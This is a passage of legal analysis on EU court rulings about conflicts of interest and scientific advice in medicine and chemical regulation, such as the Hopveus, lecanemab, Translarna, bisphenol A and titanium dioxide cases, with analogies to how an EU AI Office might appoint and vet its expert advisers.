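### How far the need for expertise goes

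The General Court's second reason for dismissing the case was that the experts had no conflict of interest, because the EMA's policy allowed them to take part. The Court of Justice therefore had to decide whether complying with the policy was enough.

The Court reaffirmed the broad discretion it had recognised in the Aplidin judgment, and accepted that the need for expertise can justify softening the duty of objective impartiality. But under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must respect the essence of that right and be proportionate. The restrictions on experts must therefore match the importance of their interests, and the EMA may not make more experts available by choosing restrictions too weak to keep a procedure impartial. The Court's example of this was letting an expert with a current interest in a rival product join the group without any restriction.

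LexisNexis' *CJEU annuls Commission refusal of conditional marketing authorisation* (2024) predicts that this will cause difficulties, particularly for rare diseases. Drug companies have mixed interests here. A company may want its rival's consultant off the group that judges its drug, but it also wants the group to understand the drug. The industry's European federation, EFPIA, has warned that strict interpretations of conflicts of interest could make it harder to find experts, as reported in Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*.

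The same worry applies to AI, but the judgment leaves some room for compromise because it concerns members of the expert group. An authority could perhaps send written questions to a conflicted specialist, publish the answers and let others weigh them. The Court did not address that arrangement, but it would at least keep the specialist out of the confidential discussion that worried the judges.

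### When two products are rivals

Whether Expert B had a conflict of interest depended largely on whether AD04 was a rival of Hopveus. The EMA's policy defined a rival product as one that has the same clinical objective for a similar group of patients and could compete commercially. The General Court had found that the two drugs were not rivals because AD04 was for people who wanted to control their drinking but could not or did not want to stop, while Hopveus was for people who wanted to abstain.

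The Court of Justice found this too narrow. It took a test from its case law on competition between medicines, under which an authority must decide whether two products for the same condition are interchangeable or substitutable. The authority must make an overall assessment of whether patients and their prescribing doctors could see one product as a valid alternative to the other, and cannot rely on the products' objective characteristics alone.

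The fact that one drug is for drinking less and the other for stopping altogether does not rule this out, and may even encourage switching. A patient on the first drug might decide to stop drinking and change to the second, or move from the second to the first after a relapse. The General Court had not considered that a doctor might prescribe the two drugs alternately to the same patient, so its conclusion was legally wrong. The Court of Justice did not carry out the full assessment itself or find that AD04 and Hopveus were in fact rivals.

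The Commission and the EMA had also argued that Adial had not yet applied for authorisation of AD04 when the group met. This was not decisive either, because the Court's test is whether the products would compete if both reached the market.

For AI models, the corresponding question would be whether customers could see one model as a valid alternative to another. Suppose company A sells its model mainly to programmers and company B sells a general assistant. An authority that relied on the General Court's approach might stop after finding that the two have different purposes. Under the test in *Hopveus*, it would also have to ask whether A's customers could use B's model for programming, and whether they already switch between the two. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, so many of them would probably count as rivals.

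Because the test is also forward-looking, an expert who helps B train an unreleased model could have a conflict of interest when assessing A's model, even though customers cannot yet buy B's. A tie to a company that only makes chips would not fit the rival-product test, so a developer would have to explain why the tie raised a legitimate doubt for another reason.

### Why sitting out the vote did not help

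The General Court had held that Expert B could participate fully in the work on Hopveus, even if the two drugs were rivals. It read the EMA's table to mean that a principal investigator had to withdraw only when the group was reviewing the investigator's own product, and then only from the final deliberations and the vote.

The Court of Justice said that the EMA could not interpret or apply its policy in this way. It noted that the policy did not define "relevant medicinal product", but it did not need to settle the meaning. Even if the phrase covered rival products, so that Expert B could join the discussion but not the final stage, this restriction would not protect objective impartiality enough. The company that sponsors an investigator's trial may have a considerable commercial interest in the refusal of a competing drug. An investigator who takes part in the group's work on that drug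 therefore raises a legitimate doubt about impartiality, even if the investigator does not vote.

This fits the Court's view of collective deliberation. If members influence each other mainly through discussion, an expert who leaves just before the vote has already had a chance to persuade the others. An AI regulator would be unwise to let a rival company's adviser attend the technical meetings and abstain only from the vote.

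The Court applied the same reasoning to consultants such as Expert A. Someone who currently advises a company on an individual medicine may not join an ad hoc group that is re-examining a rival of that medicine, even as an ordinary member. This applies even though the EMA's policy treated advice on an individual medicine more leniently than general advice to a company.

D & A Pharma succeeded on this point although it had not challenged the lawfulness of the policy. The Court accepted that the General Court had no duty to examine that question, but held that the EMA still had to read its policy consistently with the Charter. An AI developer could make the same argument if the AI Office defended an appointment by citing its own rules on declarations of interest. It would still be safer to challenge the rules as well, in case the judges found that the wording of the rules could not be read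 consistently with the Charter.

### The broken promise that annulled the refusal

These errors were enough to overturn the General Court's judgment but not to annul the Commission's refusal. For that, the Court of Justice still had to decide D & A Pharma's original lawsuit. It could have sent the case back, as it did with Aplidin, but it had all it needed to decide the case itself. It accepted the first argument, that the CHMP should have consulted the advisory group on psychiatry, and annulled the refusal on that ground alone.

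Several summaries obscure this. Baratta (2024), in *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check*, attributes the annulment to an expert's conflict of interest and does not mention the advisory group on psychiatry. The headline of LexisNexis' summary mentions it, but presents the failure to consult it as a breach of impartiality, which is not how the Court reasoned. Van Bael & Bellis' *Court of Justice of European Union Clarifies Impartiality Requirements for Experts* (2024) correctly notes that the EMA also breached its own procedural guidelines. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), covers the guidelines last and says that one expert "had a conflict of interest". The judgment does not go that far, since the judges never decided whether either expert worked on a rival of Hopveus.

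The EU regulation on medicines lets a company ask the CHMP to consult an advisory group when re-examining an opinion, but the CHMP does not have to agree. The EMA had limited this freedom in its own published guidelines, where it wrote that, if the company asks, "the CHMP will systematically consult the SAG" (scientific advisory group). It provided for an ad hoc group only in fields of medicine that had no standing group.

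The Court applied the general principle of EU law that an authority limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines and announces that it will apply them to certain cases. As a general rule, it cannot then depart from them without risking a breach of principles such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations. D & A Pharma had made its request in time and had given reasons, so the CHMP had to consult the standing group if the treatment of alcohol dependence fell mainly within psychiatry.

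The Commission had a sensible explanation for the CHMP's choice. A company has no right to choose its assessors, and the procedure is meant to get the best advice for public health. Alcohol dependence involves several branches of medicine, and patients may also have liver disease or neurological problems, so the CHMP wanted addiction specialists. It had also invited the members of the psychiatry group to the ad hoc meeting, and three had accepted, so the Commission saw no risk that the advice would be inconsistent with earlier opinions.

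The Court answered that the CHMP could have had both by convening the psychiatry group and inviting addiction and liver specialists to join it. A standing group has twelve core members, appointed for three years, who represent different schools of thought and always include a specialist in trial methods and statistics. The CHMP can add experts on particular questions to this core.

The timing also counted against the CHMP. Under the guidelines, the CHMP chooses which group to consult before it writes the questions. But in an email of 6 March 2020, the EMA explained that an ad hoc group was more appropriate because of the specific questions the CHMP wanted to ask. The Court held that the questions could justify adding experts to the standing group, but not replacing it.

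Whether a treatment belongs mainly to psychiatry is a scientific question, and EU judges would intervene only for manifest error or a similarly serious fault. If the CHMP had examined the question and concluded that alcohol dependence belonged mainly to another field, D & A Pharma would have had a much harder case. But the file contained no such examination, so the Court had no scientific judgment to defer to. Neither the EMA nor the Commission disputed that alcohol dependence falls within psychiatry, as it does in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

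The Court of Justice treated the failure to consult the right group as a breach of an essential procedural requirement, which made both the EMA's opinion and the refusal based on it void. The General Court had held that the choice of group could not have affected the result, but the Court of Justice annulled the refusal without asking what the psychiatry group would have advised.

D & A Pharma did not win on every point. It had also asked for the psychiatry group to meet with its 2019 members, but EU courts cannot give agencies such orders. It had sued the EMA as well as the Commission, and had to pay the EMA's costs in the General Court because the Commission alone had made the decision. During the appeal, it offered a doctoral thesis on whether sodium oxybate, the active substance in Hopveus, works against alcohol dependence. The Court refused to admit the thesis because appeals do not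 normally allow new evidence. The appeal judges therefore did not consider whether the drug was effective. According to the EMA's *Hopveus* page, the Commission returned the CHMP's opinion to the agency.

An AI developer could use the same argument without knowing anything about the experts' finances. Suppose the AI Office announces that it will consult a standing group of biologists whenever a developer disputes a finding that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the Office then asks three security consultants instead, the developer needs only the announcement and proof that it made its request properly, which are much easier to get than evidence of an undisclosed contract. The developer's case would be weaker if the Office had said only that it "may" consult the biologists. The ruling thus gives regulators a reason to promise less, although vague procedures would make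 it harder for them to show that they offer enough guarantees of impartiality.

### Questions the Court left open

The ruling on impartiality in *Hopveus* is still authoritative even though the annulment rests on the guidelines. The Court needed that ruling to overturn the General Court's judgment, and the Commission relied on it when it withdrew the Aplidin refusal. But a developer could not cite *Hopveus* as a case in which the Court examined an expert's ties, found a conflict of interest and annulled the decision because of it.

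The Court expressly left open whether the EMA could limit its rule on rival products to cases with only one or two rivals and to people in leading roles. It raised the possibility that limiting the rule this way "unduly restricts" the duty of objective impartiality, which suggests it had some doubt. It also did not decide whether the EMA's policy as a whole was lawful.

It is also unclear how the ruling applies to past ties. The Court discussed experts with current interests in a rival product, and an investigator who was running a rival's trial while the group was meeting. Neither description covers an expert who stopped advising a rival AI developer two years earlier. A court would presumably ask how important the work was and whether the expert still stood to gain from it, in line with the Court's statement that restrictions should match the importance of the interest.

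The Court also did not rule on a trial investigator who joins the discussion of the drug being tested in that trial. Such an expert would be more likely to favour the applicant, so the applicant would have little reason to complain. The equivalent for AI would be an adviser paid by company A who helps the AI Office decide not to designate A's model. A rival or a campaign group might object, but would first have to establish standing.

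It is also unclear how far the rule extends to large bodies. The Court based it on the influence that each member may have in a group's confidential discussions. That reasoning fits a handful of AI specialists drafting an assessment better than a vote among 60 people, most of whom may never have discussed the model with the conflicted member. The Commission could argue that such a member had no realistic chance of influencing the result. The developer would reply that the Court has already refused to make challengers prove influence, and that nobody outside the panel can know who persuaded whom.

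## After Hopveus: voided advice, repeated reviews and new rules

When the Court of Justice delivered its *Hopveus* judgment on 14 March 2024, the EMA was still assessing other medicines with help from experts it had vetted under the same rules. A decision that relied on their advice could have been challenged on the same grounds. Without waiting for more lawsuits, the EMA discarded its neurology advisory group's advice on two drugs, lecanemab and Translarna, and then rewrote its policy on conflicts of interest.

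### Lecanemab: a delay of about three months

Lecanemab (Leqembi) is an Alzheimer's drug from Eisai and Biogen. The neurology group discussed it on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment. On 22 March, Eisai announced that the EMA had annulled the group's advice and would hold another meeting (Pink Sheet, *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*, 2024). Eisai also lost its chance to present its case to the CHMP in person on 19 March. The problem was how the EMA had handled experts' interests, not the drug itself.

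The CHMP's agenda for late June included a new hearing, according to the EMA's *Minutes for the meeting on 24-27 June 2024* (2024), so the voided meeting delayed Eisai by about three months. The rest of the wait had scientific causes. In July the CHMP recommended refusal because it thought the drug's modest benefit did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. After a re-examination, it recommended approval in November for a narrower group that excluded patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises this risk. The Commission authorised lecanemab in April 2025, 13 months after the cancelled hearing.

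Three months is a long time for patients with a progressive disease, but a lawsuit can take much longer. D & A Pharma waited almost four years for the Court to annul the refusal of Hopveus. An authority that finds a conflict of interest before it decides can repeat one meeting, but after a judgment it may have to repeat most of the procedure.

### Translarna: what the ruling added

Translarna was already on the market, so delay benefited its maker, PTC Therapeutics. In 2014 the Commission gave the drug a conditional authorisation for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The company had to run further studies to confirm that the drug worked, and two of them failed to do so. The second included 185 patients whose walking was already declining, the group most likely to benefit. After 18 months, the distance they could walk in six minutes had fallen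 by about 82 metres on Translarna and 90 metres on a placebo, a difference that may well be due to chance.

The dates below come mainly from the EMA's *Translarna* announcement and from statements by PTC Therapeutics.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2014 | The Commission grants the conditional authorisation |
| 5 September 2023 | The neurology advisory group meets |
| 14 September 2023 | The CHMP recommends against renewal |
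| 4 October 2023 | PTC requests a re-examination |
| 25 January 2024 | The CHMP confirms its opinion; an advisory group has also met in January |
| 14 March 2024 | The Court of Justice rules in *Hopveus* |
| May 2024 | The Commission returns the opinion with questions about data; the EMA voids the advice and restarts |
| 27 June 2024 | The CHMP, with advice from a new group, again recommends against renewal |
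| 11 July 2024 | PTC requests another re-examination |
| October 2024 | The CHMP confirms its opinion |
| 28 March 2025 | The Commission decides not to renew the authorisation |

In May 2024, the Commission asked whether the data were comprehensive enough for a conclusion, and whether new material, including three recent publications, might change it. That month the EMA also decided, because of *Hopveus*, to convene a new advisory group and return to that stage of the procedure. The EMA (2024) gave the Commission's questions and *Hopveus* as separate reasons. According to PTC, the agency treated the September 2023 meeting and every later step as invalid, and would also disregard the advice from January.

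The four months between the January opinion and the restart seem mostly due to the new data, which reached the Commission while it was deciding, although the ruling also came in this period. The two causes overlapped from late May to late June, and the CHMP dealt with both in a single opinion. The re-examination from July to October is most clearly due to the ruling. PTC had already had one re-examination and probably got another only because the restart had produced a new opinion. Neither cause obviously explains why the Commission then took five more months to decide. By this estimate, the ruling alone accounts for three to five of the 14 months between the January opinion and the final decision.

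The new experts may have given more positive advice, but the result was the same. PTC Therapeutics' *Update to the EU Duchenne Community* (2024) reports that they thought the evidence from STRIDE, a registry of treated patients, "should not be ignored", though PTC had an obvious interest in stressing this. The CHMP looked at the registry again and still found it inconclusive. The STRIDE patients had taken the drug between 2015 and 2022, while doctors had followed the untreated comparison group between 2006 and 2016, and the committee saw several other differences and biases.

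Translarna stayed authorised for 18 months after the first negative opinion, and for more than ten and a half years in all. When PTC announced the new review in May 2024, its share price rose by about 21% before US markets opened, according to Fierce Pharma's *3rd time's the charm?* (2024). PTC also suspended its revenue forecast of $600 million to $680 million for the year. That forecast covered the whole company, so it does not show what the extra months in Europe were worth. Individual countries could still allow the drug's use after the final decision, according to PTC Therapeutics (2025). On 17 June 2025 French ministers decided to end reimbursement of the drug, according to Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025).

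Most AI developers would be in PTC's position rather than Eisai's, because they do not normally need the Commission's permission to release a model. Suppose the AI Office is about to designate a model that falls below the computing threshold, and then discovers that one of its advisers works for a rival. If it obtains the advice again, the designation will be much easier to defend in court. In the meantime, the developer can go on selling the model without the extra duties, which is a serious drawback if the model is dangerous.

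### Hopveus itself, and sodium oxybate

D & A Pharma won the case that prompted these changes, but it has gained little so far. In June 2026, more than two years after the judgment, the European Medicines Agency was still "taking the necessary steps" to implement it and had announced no new opinion on Hopveus.

By then the EMA was also reviewing other medicines with the same active substance, sodium oxybate. The French medicines agency had received an application for a generic version. Based on three studies, it doubted that the substance works against alcohol dependence, and it was also worried about abuse. At its request, the EMA (2025) opened a review in June 2025. The review covered Alcover, a liquid medicine that Italy authorised in 1991 and Austria in 1999. It did not cover Hopveus, which has no authorisation, but the result matters to Hopveus's maker, D & A Pharma, since the company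 describes its solid product as fully bioequivalent to Alcover.

On 17 September 2026 the CHMP concluded that Alcover's benefits still outweigh its risks, according to the EMA's *Sodium oxybate-containing syrup and oral solution for alcohol dependence*. It found no new safety concerns but wanted the companies to run new studies of how well the medicine works, as a condition of keeping their authorisations. The opinion then went to the Commission for a binding decision.

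This helps D & A Pharma only a little. The CHMP found methodological weaknesses in the later studies of sodium oxybate, much as it had in the trials of Hopveus in 2020. But this time it was deciding whether to take an old medicine off the market, which authorities need good grounds to do, whereas a company seeking a first authorisation has to prove that its drug works.

### The rewritten policy

The EMA's board adopted a revised conflict-of-interest policy, Policy 0044, in December 2024, and it took effect on 1 May 2025. *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) attributes the revision to the Aplidin and *Hopveus* judgments.

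The most important change is that the new policy drops the narrow rule on rival products. An expert who currently advises a company on a medicine, or runs a company's trial of it, must stay out of work on every medicine for the same condition, including the discussion as well as the final deliberations and vote. The investigator testing AD04 could therefore no longer discuss Hopveus, because both drugs are for alcohol dependence. Nobody would have to work out whether patients might switch between them.

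The same rule would be much harsher for AI. A specialist who advises on a heart drug can still assess cancer drugs, but a current tie to one AI developer would probably exclude an expert from discussing any other developer's model.

The EMA also brought the rules for advisory groups closer to those for its committees. Employees of drug companies, people who advise them on general matters and people who own their shares cannot take part in any of the EMA's work, although investments through diversified, independently managed funds do not count. One remaining difference is that someone who advises on one specific medicine cannot sit on a committee but can join an advisory group discussing a different condition.

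Some restrictions last for three years after a tie ends. This cooling-off period applies to former employees, consultants and trial investigators, but not to people who have sold their shares or whose grants have run out. A member who intends to take a job with a drug company must tell the EMA immediately, even before signing a contract, and the EMA excludes that member from its work from the day it is notified.

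The new rules apply the Aplidin judgment in detail through a new category for research organisations, which includes university hospitals. People who work for, or collaborate with, a hospital unit that makes medicines face the same ban as drug company staff, while their colleagues elsewhere in the hospital only have to stay out of the hospital's own applications. Researchers who develop a drug under an agreement with a company cannot join committees, but can sit on advisory groups if they avoid that drug and others for the same condition.

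The EMA is more lenient about grants. If a company's grant to a university supports an expert's own work, the expert cannot be rapporteur for that company's medicines but can still take part as an ordinary member. The AI Office could adopt a similar rule for professors whose laboratories receive money from developers. Doing so would carry some risk, because the Court of Justice has not ruled on whether such a rule offers enough guarantees of impartiality.

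The policy still lets the EMA call on specialists it would normally have to exclude, but only as expert witnesses and only when few people have the necessary knowledge. They may give written or oral testimony but cannot take part in the group's discussions, deliberations or conclusions. When they testify about a product in person, they attend only the part of the meeting at which the company is present, and the company can question them. This should address much of the Court's concern in *Hopveus*.

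### Fears of a smaller pool of experts

BioMed Alliance's *Medical societies call on EMA to maintain balanced approach* (2024) put the main objection on behalf of 35 medical and research societies. Leading specialists usually have several roles in research, teaching and regulation, so rigid rules may exclude the people an authority most needs. The alliance was particularly worried about rare diseases and some children's illnesses, which have few specialists.

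The EMA's *Outcome of Public consultation on Policy 0044* (2025) records similar points that others made in the autumn 2024 consultation. One organisation of health professionals explained that doctors who treat rare diseases need to take part in trials because the trials would otherwise have too few patients. It feared that a three-year cooling-off period would exclude these doctors. That fear is somewhat exaggerated, since a former investigator who is an ordinary member has to avoid only the drug in the trial. It is more justified for doctors whose trials are still running, because they must avoid every drug for the condition.

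Specialists in nuclear medicine pointed out that most leading research centres have their own cyclotron, a machine that produces radioactive substances for medical use. If having one made a centre a drug manufacturer, the EMA would lose nearly all of these centres. The agency replied that the policy does not cover most products that hospitals make for their own patients, but it kept the restriction for advanced therapies, such as those based on cells or genes.

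The drug industry was divided. A trade association warned against excluding experts after commercial trials, especially as the EU wants more such trials. Another industry respondent thought that "the same condition" could cover more products than the old definition of rivals, which would be a problem in fields like gene therapy. But one company wanted rapporteurs permanently banned from assessing a former employer's products. One industry suggestion was for the EMA to appoint a hearing officer to examine complaints about fairness during the procedure and so prevent unnecessary lawsuits. An AI developer might well prefer this to a judgment several years later.

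The EMA clarified some definitions but left the main principles unchanged, because it believed the judgments required them. It expected little or no effect on its committees, whose rapporteurs are mostly long-standing employees of national regulators. It accepted that specialists for advisory groups might become harder to find, and said it might have to turn to doctors who treat a disease but have not taken part in trials. The objections are based on experience rather than on counts of excluded experts, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

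The AI Office can also draw on less obvious sources of expertise. Government testing institutes employ some people with the right skills, and security researchers or biologists can judge certain dangers without having worked for a developer. These experts may know less about how the newest models work, just as a doctor who has never run a clinical trial may be less able to spot flaws in one.

### Experts with strong opinions

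Two drug companies and a patient organisation wanted the EMA to address non-financial bias. One of the companies cited lecanemab, complaining that the experts who remained in the neurology group's meetings had publicly supported competing scientific theories and were therefore sceptical about the drug. If that is right, excluding people with ties to industry can tilt a group against a drug, because people who believe in a treatment are also more likely to have worked on it. But the company is unnamed, and a scientist may doubt a drug for good reasons.

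The EMA refused to screen experts for their views. It argued that screening would not respect freedom of speech and could go well beyond what impartiality requires, and that a group's members bring different perspectives anyway. The AI Office could cite this if a developer objects to an adviser who has called its models dangerous, but it is only an agency's position. The point about different perspectives also gives the Office a reason to choose advisers who disagree with one another.

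### A likely target for the next challenge

No EU court appears to have ruled on the revised policy yet, but its treatment of past ties looks vulnerable to challenge. Slides by the EMA (2025) confirm that, for ordinary members of an advisory group, the cooling-off period covers only the former company's medicines or the medicine the expert worked on. Someone who stopped advising on a drug last month can therefore help to assess its competitor. Only people in certain key roles, such as rapporteurs, have to avoid all medicines for the same condition.

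The cooling-off period thus mainly prevents experts from favouring a company they used to work for. D & A Pharma and PharmaMar complained instead that experts with ties to a rival might be too hard on their drugs. In the consultation, PharmaMar asked the EMA to extend its restrictions on experts' current and former organisations to competing products, but the agency kept the narrower rule. A company that lost an authorisation on such an expert's advice could argue that *Hopveus* requires the restriction to match the importance of the interest, and that it does not. The EMA would answer that a former consultant no longer gains anything if the rival succeeds, which is a good argument unless the consultant hopes to be hired again.

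## Bisphenol A and titanium dioxide: challenges to EU chemical assessments

Chemical companies also sue over EU scientific assessments, but they mostly challenge the science rather than the experts' conflicts of interest. This is usually harder, because judges overturn a scientific finding only for manifest error. Plastics producers failed to show such an error in the bisphenol A assessment. Makers and users of titanium dioxide succeeded, because a committee had overlooked a property of the particles in the main study it relied on.

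### What *Pfizer* requires of scientific advice

European farmers used to mix small doses of antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, into animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but in December the Council, where national ministers sit, banned it and three other antibiotics across the EU. Pfizer sued, and in September 2002 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the ban, according to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

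*Pfizer* is still the starting point for EU law on scientific advice. In complex matters like this one, the authority must have experts assess the risk before it takes preventive measures. *Precautionary principle*, a note on the case in the *German Law Journal*, quotes the judgment's requirement that their advice be based on excellence, independence and transparency. The court called such an assessment an important guarantee against arbitrary decisions. But the company had not accused any committee member of a conflict of interest, so the court did not have to decide which ties would make an expert too dependent. The EU courts took up that question much later, in the drug cases.

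The judges also said that an authority may depart from its experts' opinion, because scientists do not carry political responsibility for the decision. But it must give reasons, and these must be on a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The Council met this standard. It rejected the committee's conclusion but accepted parts of its analysis and relied on reports from several other expert bodies. In a parallel case about another of the four antibiotics, the authorities had not obtained the committee's opinion. The court let that ban stand too, but said that authorities may act without such an opinion only in exceptional circumstances and if something else guarantees scientific objectivity.

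Under *Pfizer*, the Commission could designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the AI scientific panel advised that it posed none, but the Commission would need technical reasons as good as the panel's, perhaps from its own evaluation. The same rule would make it hard to save a decision after discovering that an adviser had a conflict of interest. If the Commission set the affected advice aside, it would have to replace it with something of similar quality, probably by asking other experts.

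### How bisphenol A came onto the list

Manufacturers use bisphenol A mainly to make polycarbonate plastics and epoxy resins, and also in thermal paper, such as till receipts. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) keeps a list of substances of very high concern, whose use may later require EU authorisation. ECHA listed bisphenol A in January 2017 as toxic to reproduction, and added that July that it disrupts human hormones. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *PlasticsEurope v ECHA* (2023) concerns ECHA's third finding, that bisphenol A also disrupts the hormones of wildlife.

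Germany's Federal Environment Agency proposed this finding in August 2017 and supplied the scientific dossier, which ECHA published for comment. PlasticsEurope, the trade association for European plastics producers, commented in October, and the German agency replied to all the comments. The file then went to ECHA's Member State Committee, which represents the EU countries. If this committee is unanimous, ECHA has to list the substance. In December the committee agreed with no votes against and four abstentions, and ECHA updated the list on 3 January 2018.

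The experts concluded that bisphenol A acts like the hormone oestrogen in certain fish and interferes with thyroid hormones in certain amphibians. They used a weight-of-evidence approach, which means combining many studies when no single one is enough. The most reliable and informative studies served as key studies, and less reliable ones could only support their findings.

PlasticsEurope argued that ECHA had ignored good studies that contradicted its hypothesis, used poor ones that supported it, and given more weight to supporting evidence. The association presented this as a mistake in handling evidence, though it comes close to an accusation of bias. None of its four original arguments was that the experts lacked impartiality.

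The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in March 2023. It held that ECHA does not have to include every study, particularly for one of the most studied substances in the world, and may leave out those it has plausible reasons to consider irrelevant. Omitting a study is a manifest error only if the study was reliable and would have made the final decision implausible. ECHA may also use weak studies, as long as it takes their weakness into account. The judges found that ECHA had sorted the studies by their reliability rather than their conclusions.

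The association also pointed out that bisphenol A breaks down quickly and hardly accumulates in living things, unlike other chemicals on the list. ECHA's concern was instead that the effects were severe and irreversible, and that a safe level was difficult to determine because some effects appear only at certain life stages or in certain seasons. The Court accepted that this uncertainty justified caution. It refused to consider the complaint that ECHA had disregarded work by other EU bodies, because this was a dispute about facts rather than law.

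PlasticsEurope had already lost two lawsuits over the earlier listings, and an appeal in one of them, according to ClientEarth (2023), an environmental law group that supported ECHA in court. These losses suggest that a company is unlikely to win if its real complaint is that the experts should have weighed the evidence differently.

### The mistake about titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in products such as paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment preferred a weaker category, suspected carcinogen, and adopted its opinion by consensus in September 2017, according to the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). The Commission adopted the weaker classification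 for powders in which at least 1% of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less, small enough to breathe in.

The committee relied mainly on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats that had breathed titanium dioxide dust developed lung tumours. A well-known weakness of such experiments is that too much dust can overwhelm the cells that clear it from the lungs. The tumours may then be due to the quantity of dust and provide little evidence about the substance itself. The committee therefore had to check that the overload had not been excessive.

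This check depends on how much space the dust takes up in the lungs, which researchers calculate by dividing its weight by its density. The committee used the density of single, solid particles of titanium dioxide. But very small particles tend to stick together in clumps, which have gaps and so take up more space than the same weight of solid material.

The density of the dust can determine whether an experiment passes the check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lungs contain 12 milligrams of dust and can cope with 5 cubic millimetres. If the dust weighs 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, it fills 3 cubic millimetres and the experiment passes. If it has formed loose clumps that weigh only 1.5 milligrams per cubic millimetre, it fills 8 cubic millimetres and the experiment fails.

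The General Court found in November 2022 that the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account, which made its conclusion about the overload implausible. The Commission had adopted the committee's opinion and so made the same manifest error, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) explains. The General Court annulled the classification for this error and also because the law covers only substances with an intrinsic property to cause cancer, whereas the danger here came from inhaling a large amount of particles of a certain size.

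An earlier case about coal tar pitch involved a similar mistake. The Commission had classified the pitch as dangerous to aquatic life by adding up the toxicity of its ingredients as if they all dissolved in water, but the pitch hardly dissolves at all. The General Court annulled the classification, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2017. In both cases the experts had applied a standard method without addressing a known fact that might have made it unsuitable.

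### What the appeal changed

France and the Commission appealed, and at first seemed to have a good chance. In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta recommended overturning the annulment in a non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, an analysis for the law firm Fieldfisher, sets out her reasoning. Ćapeta thought the committee had known about the clumping and had chosen the standard density anyway. It had not explained this choice clearly, but that did not prove it had ignored the problem. In her view the General Court had simply disagreed with the scientists, and "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists".

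On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment, but on narrower grounds (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). It held that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, which was a scientific question. But an authority with broad discretion must be able to show that it actually used that discretion, and nothing in the committee's opinion showed that it had taken the clumping into account when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty did not excuse this. The Court did not rule on the dispute about intrinsic properties.

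The Commission also argued that an error in one calculation could not invalidate an opinion based on the weight of evidence. The Court replied that experts may give some evidence more weight than the rest, and that the committee had treated the overload calculation as decisive for accepting the Heinrich study. In the bisphenol A case, by contrast, PlasticsEurope challenged many studies but could not show that excluding or including any of them would have made the result implausible.

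The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux doubts the Court's distinction between checking whether experts considered a factor and checking whether they judged it correctly. He argues that judges cannot say the committee had to consider clumping without first accepting that clumping is relevant, which is already a scientific view. This is a fair criticism, but the distinction still has practical value for regulators. If the committee had discussed the clumping and given a plausible reason for using the standard density, the judges would probably have accepted its choice.

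The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, also calls the judgment contradictory and fears that it will invite more lawsuits from industry. It may, but the companies will not necessarily win. A Polish chemicals firm and the tyre maker Goodyear challenged the classification of a rubber additive as toxic to reproduction, and the General Court dismissed their challenge on 21 January 2026, according to Freyr Solutions' *European Union's General Court upholds reproductive toxicant classification of DAPD*.

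### Why companies rarely accuse the experts of bias

No EU judgment appears to have annulled a decision because an expert at ECHA or the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had a conflict of interest. Companies have seldom sought annulment on that ground. When producers of melamine, a chemical used in resins, challenged its listing, their procedural complaint concerned their right to be heard rather than experts' conflicts of interest. The General Court ruled in July 2025 that the law gave them only a right to submit comments, as Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms ECHA's decision identifying melamine as substance* reports.

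A dispute over the fungicide mancozeb came closer to a conflict-of-interest challenge, though it concerned the Commission's timing rather than any expert's ties. The manufacturers said that the Commission had lacked impartiality because it made a proposal on renewing the approval before the country leading the assessment had finished its work. The General Court rejected this argument in 2023 because the final decision came after that assessment.

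The best-known case about EFSA's experts concerned access to documents. The campaign groups ClientEarth and PAN Europe wanted to know which outside expert had made which comment on draft guidance about pesticides. EFSA had released the comments and the experts' names but would not match them. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled for the groups because critics had accused EFSA of using experts with links to industry, and people could not check each expert's impartiality without this information. The Court did not find that any expert was biased. An AI developer could cite this ruling to ask who wrote what in a panel's assessment, though the Commission would have stronger arguments for secrecy if the text described how to misuse a model.

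One likely reason for the lack of bias complaints is that experts who have consulted for the chemical industry are more likely to sympathise with its companies than to want them to lose. Many companies make or use titanium dioxide, and a classification affects them all. In the drug cases, by contrast, a single company was applying for approval, and the experts had worked on rival products.

ECHA's committees are also harder to challenge because of how their members are chosen. Each member state appoints its own member of the Member State Committee, and ECHA asks governments to choose people for their role and relevant experience. Member states nominate candidates for the risk committee, and ECHA's management board appoints members from among them. EU legislators set up the Member State Committee so that governments could reach agreement there, so a company relying on *August Wolff* would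 need to show more than that the German member will support a German proposal. It could show, for instance, that the German agency was also defending its own ban in court.

Companies can also see more of ECHA's process than drug companies could see in the Aplidin and *Hopveus* cases, where the advisory groups' discussions were confidential. ECHA's committee members must declare their interests every year in a public register, and ECHA can invite industry associations and campaign groups to observe meetings. A company that notices a problem can raise it while ECHA still has time to replace someone.

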